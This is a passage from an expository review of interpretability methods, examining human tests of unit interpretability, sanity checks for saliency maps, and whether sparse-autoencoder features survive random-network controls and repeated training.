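Success on the easy test is still better evidence than a viewer's impression, because participants make predictions that the network's responses can prove wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that all nine networks were much more interpretable on this test than a random black box, for which they would expect 50 per cent of answers to be correct. If everyone were guessing, at least 24 of the 30 answers for a unit would be correct only about 7 times in 10,000.

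However, 50 per cent may be the wrong baseline. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating reference pictures with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range, which should give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

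People could choose the right photograph by elimination. If the weakly activating pictures show corn and one of the test photographs does too, the other is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects. If elimination alone gave a success rate of 60 per cent, people would get at least 24 of 30 answers right about 17 times in 1,000, so that score is considerably weaker evidence than it would be against a baseline of 50 per cent.

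Elimination uses real information about the unit, because it relies on what activates the unit least. But Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the rectifier, which sets negative values to zero. The inputs that make a unit most negative therefore often give the next layer the same zero as other inputs that leave the unit inactive.

Colin and colleagues also argue that the different baselines change which network is more interpretable. The earlier scores were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32, which is 23 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32. But ViT-B/32 also had more room above its baseline. As a share of the possible improvement, the two are equal:

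$$\frac{83-60}{100-60} \approx 0.57, \qquad \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6} \approx 0.57.$$

The control gives good reason to distrust small differences between networks in the forced choice, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking.

### Pointing to features and describing them

To keep people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two other tasks. They tested SAE features because single units are often polysemantic. Their results therefore don't show how well people understand units. All six networks were vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images without class labels and serve as a basis for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP both match images with text.

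The researchers picked 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad class, and trained a simple classifier on each network's output. For each photograph, they selected the three features that mattered most to the classifier's answer. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. Participants saw an optimised image for a feature, nine top images, and heatmaps showing where the feature responded in them. They then did one of two tasks:

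- Click on the place in a new photograph where the feature responds most.
- Describe in a few words what the feature represents, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The click score compares the chosen pixel with a heatmap made by RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records how the feature's activation changes. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share below the heatmap's average. The score is

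$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If 80 per cent of pixels are below the average and the clicked pixel is higher than 95 per cent of all pixels, the score is $0.5 + 0.15/0.4 = 0.875$.

The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the most active parts of the top images, which they call plausibility. Mismatched descriptions and images score about 0.19 on average. The researchers also measured agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Excluding inattentive participants left about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives each network's results, including click scores (out of 100) recalculated with a second heatmap method, HSIC.

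| Network | Clicks (RISE) | Clicks (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored lower on clicks, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, a network of comparable size trained on labels. However, ViT-B's lead in the click task shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4 with the second heatmap method. ViT-B was also the only network trained on labels in the comparison at equal size. The researchers chose features by their importance for classification, which may have favoured networks trained to classify.

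Their main explanation is that features of the foundation models tend to respond over larger, less focused areas, which makes it harder for a viewer to tell what a feature responds to. Networks with more focused features had higher click scores (rank correlation 0.91). DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 on the click task.

Some of this correlation may come from the task itself, since it is obvious where to click when a feature responds in one small area. Plausibility correlated even more strongly with locality (0.99), but the researchers calculated plausibility from small crops around the most active spot, which also suits focused features. Locality's correlation with agreement (0.82) is better evidence because agreement doesn't depend on clicks or crops.

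Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is largely independent of how well a network performs, but they tested only six networks, too few to establish this. Interpretability correlated negatively with accuracy, both in classification and in dividing images into labelled regions, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.77. None were statistically significant, but a real trade-off could easily have produced them.

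Participants can't solve the new tasks by elimination, but they can still use other shortcuts. Someone who always clicked on the main object would probably do well, because features that matter for classifying a photograph often respond to that object. The click task also doesn't test whether participants can tell if a feature is active, so someone who believes that a feature detects animals could click correctly on many dogs without noticing that the feature doesn't respond to cats.

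The confidence ratings are another reason not to rely on how clear a picture seems. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest scores for agreement and for clicks based on RISE.

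## Whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned

When a photograph of a bird on a branch strongly activates a unit, the activation alone doesn't show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. A saliency map could show which, because it marks the pixels that most affect the unit. If the marks were correct and fell on the bird in many such photographs, "branch detector" would be an implausible label for the unit.

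Saliency maps are hard to check for correctness because nobody knows in advance what a correct map looks like. Different methods also give different maps, which affected the results of Colin and colleagues' click task. Most research on the reliability of saliency maps concerns class scores, which are the activations of output units. Researchers can also compute the maps for hidden units, but a method that works for class scores may not work for hidden units.

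### How the main methods compute a map

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each pixel affects the chosen unit. These maps are noisy, so other methods change the calculation to get cleaner pictures.

Guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass back through rectifiers. Suppose a rectifier has output $f$ and receives the gradient $R$ from the layers above. Ordinary backpropagation passes on $R$ if $f$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation also passes on 0 if $R$ is negative.

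For example, a pixel with value $x = 1$ could feed two units with activations $2x$ and $3x$, with the score equal to the first activation minus the second. The plain gradient is $2 - 3 = -1$, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. Guided backpropagation drops the second unit because its gradient is negative, and gives $+2$, so its map doesn't measure how the score would change.

Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions and $S$ the class score, then

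$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 positions, so the enlarged Grad-CAM map may not separate a beak from the rest of a bird's head. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

Other methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. Gradient × input does this directly. Integrated gradients compares the image $x$ with a baseline $\bar x$, usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

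$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - \bar x_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\big(\bar x + t(x - \bar x)\big)\,dt.$$

The values for all pixels add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when researchers erase that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. They ran this test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

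In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new copies of the small networks until these got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. The copies could only memorise the labels and did no better than chance on new images.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps before and after by calculating the rank correlation between their pixel values, once with signs and once with absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of two images, and the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map. Unrelated random maps scored close to 0 on all of these measures.

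| Method | Randomised weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, but signs change | Outline remains, but signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |

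"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concludes that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass its tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. One example uses a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for the same network with random weights. A doctor could easily take either map for an explanation of the estimate.

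Whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, the SSIM between its maps and the originals stayed about as high as it did for the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are so smooth that even quite different ones look alike in most small windows.

### Edge detectors and copies of the input

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some of the maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in an image and needs no training. They explain this with a very small network that applies one 3 × 3 filter at every position, passes each result through a rectifier and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect that pixel to active positions.

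In a uniform area, the nine positions around a pixel are either all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some positions are active and others aren't, so the gradient changes. The map therefore shows outlines even if the filter is random.

Multiplying the gradient by the image has a similar effect. The background of a digit image is black, with pixel values of 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is, and so the digit remains visible even when random numbers replace the gradient.

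*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation produces approximately a copy of the input image, regardless of the class, in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

A two-pixel patch shows why guided backpropagation can reproduce the image even when the filters are random. Let the patch be $(1, 0)$ and draw each filter's two weights from a standard normal distribution. After the rectifier, only filters with a positive first weight are active. Their average is about $(0.8, 0)$, a dimmer version of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with positive factors only, so the sum still resembles the patch. The plain gradient adds them with random signs, so they mostly cancel and leave noise.

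This proof is about random networks, but Nie and colleagues also tested a trained one, VGG-16, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The guided backpropagation maps were almost the same whichever class they chose, whereas the plain gradient changed greatly. This is a particularly serious problem for claims about single units, because if the map for one unit looks like the map for any other, it can't show what that unit responds to. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier work that also found that some methods fail to distinguish between neurons.

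Other methods have the same problem as guided backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studied a family of methods that replace the gradient with a "relevance" score and pass it down layer by layer. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Several of these methods pass down only positive relevance, which amounts to multiplying by a non-negative matrix at each layer.

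Suppose each layer multiplies by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the starting vector is $(1,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,1)$ for "dog". After three layers these have become $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$, which point in nearly the same direction. Researchers rescale the final map, so only the direction matters, and the two maps look alike.

Sixt and colleagues found this convergence in almost all the methods they tested in this family. The exception was DeepLIFT, in which positive and negative relevance influence each other as they pass back through the layers. For one photograph, a common version of LRP produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

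### How much the randomisation tests establish

A saliency map can also be the same for a trained network and a random one because it is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a digit image contains nothing except the digit. Both networks may respond to the digit, and a good method would then mark it for both.

They therefore designed tasks where they knew the correct map. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from the espresso's group. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for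 this network, but it marked both photographs for a random network and for one without this training.

So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, although the evidence here is example maps rather than similarity scores. The objection about later layers still stands, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that could differ in every layer. A network that has learned to ignore baboons might suppress them in its early layers, and the map would show this even if the choice of output made little difference.

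Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the test from the other side, arguing that it rewards noise. Apart from a factor for average brightness, the SSIM of two maps $A$ and $B$ in a small window is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the result is about 0.8. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the result. A method that returned random noise would therefore do extremely well on this test. Gradients in deep networks with rectifiers resemble noise, which helps them pass.

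They also argue that a correct map should often keep some of its structure after randomisation. Randomising the upper layers doesn't change the activations below them, and strong activations will probably still contribute most to the output. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are five times as strong, and both groups feed into a unit through random weights. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total is larger only about 6 per cent of the time.

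In networks such as ResNet-34, activations can also bypass a layer through a skip connection. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the originals, so a correct map shouldn't have changed completely.

The result also depends on whether one keeps the signs of the values in the map. In a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, two of the inventors of integrated gradients found that the method passes the test if one keeps them. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' own measurements, in which the correlation with signs fell to about zero almost immediately. A viewer who sees only the map's brightness would miss this change.

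Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. Several of them helped to invent LRP, which does badly on such tests, but their point about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on their involvement with LRP. It also shows that passing isn't enough to validate a method, since noise can pass but explains nothing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise warns against assuming that a method that passes a sanity check is valid for every task.

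Researchers still use the test but have tried to fix its flaws. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposed one version that averages out noise and another that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original test to a new kind of transformer and found more similarity with ordinary correlation than with rank correlation, so the choice of measure still affects the result.

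### Deleting the marked pixels

A deletion test changes the image but not the network. The researcher removes the pixels that the map marks most strongly and measures how far the score falls, which should happen quickly if the map is right. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This is nearly the reverse of the result from randomisation.

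A method can do well here without depending much on the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring it will lower the correct class's score, even if the method found the object only by its sharp outlines. Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion experiment had a similar problem, because looking for the main object was often enough to choose correctly.

The altered images are also unlike anything in the training data. If a researcher covers a bird's head with a grey square, the score may fall because the head is missing or because the network responds oddly to the square. Blurring is less disruptive because it keeps the colours and avoids hard edges, but Binder and colleagues admit that different replacements give different results.

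One remedy, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to remove the marked pixels from all the training images as well and train a new network on the altered images. The test images then resemble the training images, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information.

But the new network isn't the one the map described. Suppose the original network recognises buses by their wheels, and a correct map marks the wheels. After retraining on images without wheels, the new network may recognise buses equally well by their windows, and the correct map gets a bad score. A correct map can also get a bad score if the original network uses the whole bus. Removing the marked pixels then leaves a bus-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. Retraining therefore tests whether information about the class remains in the images, not what the original network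 used.

### What complete methods can't reveal

Integrated gradients appeals to many researchers because it is complete, meaning that its values add up to the difference between the network's score for the image and its score for a baseline image. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this property has a drawback. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method. A method is linear if, when a score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, it handles each function on its own.

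A score might rise or fall in response to small changes in one pixel. The theorem is roughly that, for these or any other two responses, a rich enough range of possible networks contains one network with each response, and the method gives the pixel the same value in both. A user who knows only that value can't be sure of doing better than a random guess at which response the network has.

A single pixel is enough for an example. Let its value be $x = 1$, let the baseline be black, $\bar x = 0$, and take the scores

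$$f(x) = 0.75x^2 - x, \qquad g(x) = -0.25x.$$

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and −0.25 at $x = 1$, so every complete method must give the pixel a value of −0.25 for both. But the slope of $f$ at $x = 1$ is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, while the slope of $g$ is −0.25, so making the pixel slightly brighter raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The value −0.25 correctly describes the difference from a black pixel, but a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of a small change in brightness.

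The plain gradient would be 0.5 for $f$ and −0.25 for $g$, which is right for small enough changes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to all saliency maps. Like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about optimised images, it shows only that a method can't be guaranteed to work for every network, and a method could still work for the networks people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested five saliency methods, including plain gradients, on networks trained on digits, clothing and small colour photographs. They varied single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range and checked whether each method predicted which way the output would change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. All five methods did little better than guessing.

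This test is demanding, because a single pixel rarely matters much in a photograph and most people use saliency maps to find regions. The result is still evidence against reading a map pixel by pixel.

They suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input many times and running the network on each version. This can take a lot of computation. In their example with ten pixels, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to find out with reasonable confidence whether changes of 5 per cent in the pixels can shift the output by more than 1 per cent. Testing whether one particular region matters takes much less computation.

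*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a related result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated. A computer has checked the proof, which is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit image networks.

### Recent benchmarks

Many current benchmarks score saliency maps by how well they match outlines of objects. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and outlines for each. Using the same images makes the comparison between networks fairer, but the outlines show only where the objects are. If a network recognises boats partly by the water, a correct map will mark the water and score lower for it.

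*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) tested a new method on photographs of birds. The method beat the best of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM by about 13 percentage points on insertion, which adds the marked pixels to a blank or degraded image, and by about 25 points on deletion. But Score-CAM matched the birds' outlines better on one measure of overlap. The paper suggests that the new method marks the parts that matter for the decision, which needn't cover the whole object.

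*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) introduces a variant of integrated gradients and measures the share of positive attribution that lies inside the object's outline. The variant outperforms other methods by more in evaluations that use the signs of the attributions than in those that ignore them.

Both papers compare new saliency methods with older ones, so their results don't establish that any method beats simple baselines such as an edge detector. Marking the middle of every photograph would also score fairly well against object outlines, because ImageNet objects tend to be centred. If an object fills 40 per cent of a photograph, marks spread evenly over the image would put 40 per cent of the attribution inside the object.

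A better benchmark would have a known correct answer about the network, as in Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks. The informative parts of the image also shouldn't stand out too much. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that these maps highlight features because they stand out visually, rather than because they are informative for the task. An artificial lesion in a medical scan may score highly for both reasons. To separate them, the paper calls for benchmarks in which the informative parts blend into the background.

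### Using a map for a single unit

A convolutional channel's activations already form a map, so a researcher often doesn't need a saliency method to find roughly where the channel responds. A saliency map can also show which pixels in that area mattered. Before relying on it, the researcher can compute the map for a few other channels in the same layer and for a copy of the network with random weights. If the map hardly changes, it isn't evidence about the original channel.

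If a saliency map does depend on what the network has learned, a researcher can use it to plan an experiment. For example, Yosinski and colleagues' dog-face channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. If a map marks the flowers, the researcher can measure the channel's activation with the flowers covered, then with an equal area of plain blanket covered instead. A much larger fall with the flowers covered would be good evidence that they caused the response in that photograph, whichever method produced the map. To find out whether the channel responded to their colour, their petals or some resemblance to a dog's face, the researcher would still have to edit the flowers and test other photographs.

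## Whether the same features appear in random networks and in repeated training

Researchers can test a saliency map by recomputing it for a copy of the network with random weights. The same control works for features that seem to represent concepts. If an untrained network yields features that look just as meaningful, then looking meaningful is no evidence that the trained network learned its features. Suppose 70 per cent of features from a trained network and 60 per cent from an untrained one have a clear explanation. A clear explanation then raises the odds that a feature comes from the trained network by a factor of only $70/60 \approx 1.17$.

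Another control is to repeat the training from different random starting weights. If two runs on the same data yield different features, the features depend partly on the starting weights and not only on what the network contains. Most of the recent results from both controls come from SAEs trained on language models, so they may not carry over to image networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

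Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but in one of these they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word).

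As a control that ought to fail, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

To score a feature, a language model read texts that activated the feature and wrote an explanation of it. The model then read texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

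For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The features differed in a way the scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

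$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $v$. A feature that responds only to the word "lion" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight animal names has an entropy of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random versions it tended to be lower and didn't rise. Their features probably scored well because "the word lion" is a very easy explanation to apply.

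A random network can yield such features because random weights needn't destroy the structure of the input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists their strengths and the columns of $D$ are their directions. After a layer with random weights $W$ and no rectifier, the activations are

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

A random layer keeps the same few features active but gives them new directions. An SAE could therefore recover features of the text from an untrained layer. In small experiments, random networks with rectifiers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their results.

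They conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned features. They don't claim that SAEs miss what training adds, and they note that Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

I would expect the problem to be less severe for image networks, because words are already meaningful units and pixels aren't.

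An untrained image network is more likely to pass on information about colours and edges than about dogs. In the 2012 experiment, the best neuron for detecting faces in a network with random weights was barely more accurate than always giving the same answer. But Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in untrained networks, so researchers need to compare the trained network with an untrained one in each case.

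### Known features in artificial data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data, for which they knew the correct features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, and checked how many of the original directions each one found.

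The types differ in how they keep the code sparse. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest activations for each sample, here 20, and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies such a limit to a whole batch, so some samples can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains nested groups of features, each of which has to reconstruct the data.

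When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the task was solvable. The other three types recovered almost none, although their reconstructions accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

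The frequencies explain much of this gap. With this distribution, the most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all activations, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well and still miss most of the features.

The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect. It has about 20 active features in 100 dimensions, whereas the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model used 160 in 2,304. But the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the features best.

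### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They froze either the encoder or the decoder, which holds the features' directions, and let the rest learn:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random. The SAE learns when to use each one and how strongly.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can turn, but its cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
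- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. "Probing" is the accuracy of recognising a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from a single feature, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" tests whether changing features can change one fact without changing others, for example making the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score is the average of the success rates for changing the one fact and preserving the others.

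| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model explain features and then predict from each explanation which texts would activate the feature. They report scores of 0.87 for frozen SAEs and 0.90 for trained ones on this interpretability test, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. The frozen scores come from the best variant for each test, and no single variant achieved all three.

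The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on interpretability and editing, is also much less random than it sounds. Let $r$ be a feature's random starting direction and $f$ the direction of some concept, perpendicular to $r$. The feature can then turn to

$$d = 0.8r + 0.6f,$$

which still has a cosine of 0.8 with $r$ but now has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a feature has almost no chance of lining up closely with an arbitrary concept. That is correct, but it can still learn a lot about one.

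A stricter limit partly answers this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a feature can have a cosine of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular concept, but the scores were still 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

The fully frozen decoder does badly on editing. Its score of 0.55 is hardly better than the score of about 0.5 for an edit that changed nothing, which would leave the other facts alone but fail to change the intended one. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the editing test is little help in judging any of the SAEs there.

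Across models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't establish that the two are equal. The results support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that good scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

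### Random sparse autoencoders on image networks

Korznikov and colleagues also made a small comparison on CLIP between trained SAEs from four layers and copies with entirely random weights. For rarely active features, they showed photographs from several levels of activation. Some trained features in two of the layers looked clearer than the random ones, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no scores.

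Klotz and colleagues' random SAE is better evidence about image networks, because their tests with labelled attributes and edited photographs distinguished it from trained SAEs. However, a completely random SAE is an easier baseline to beat than one with half its parts trained.

Neither comparison used an untrained image network, so neither shows whether SAEs would find features as clear in an untrained network as in a trained one. Heap and colleagues found that they do in language models.

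### Matching features between training runs

Researchers first studied repeated training by retraining whole image networks. In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several convolutional classifiers of the same design from different random weights and matched their units by how similarly they responded. Some units had close counterparts in the other networks, but others didn't. Groups of units sometimes spanned similar spaces even when the individual units differed. Li, Yosinski and colleagues used the term "convergent learning" for separately trained networks learning similar features or spaces. Olah and colleagues later reported curve detectors in several different networks, though they called their evidence anecdotal.

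Recent studies usually keep the network fixed and retrain only the SAE, so any disagreement between runs must come from the SAE.

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. To compare two SAEs, researchers pair up their features so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing the closest two first gives $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the pairing with the highest total.

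In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random starting weights changed. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

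SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features across training runs. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Adding more runs increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each still had no match in the other eight.

Shared features had better explanations on average, but many unmatched features were also easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something else. So a feature with a clear explanation may still not reappear.

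Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement was lower for larger SAEs, rose with longer training, and was higher for SAEs that use a rectifier and a sparsity penalty than for TopK ones. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

### Agreement on features and agreement on spaces

Two SAEs can disagree about every feature and still describe the same part of a network's activations. Suppose one finds four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and another finds

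$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Every feature in one set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every feature in the other, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it leaves out the encoder, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

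The unstable features mattered less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. Explanations of the unstable features also referred to word fragments more often.

Yet the unstable features had some structure in common across runs. They occupied a smaller space than the stable ones, and this space was very similar from run to run. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE did almost as well on another.

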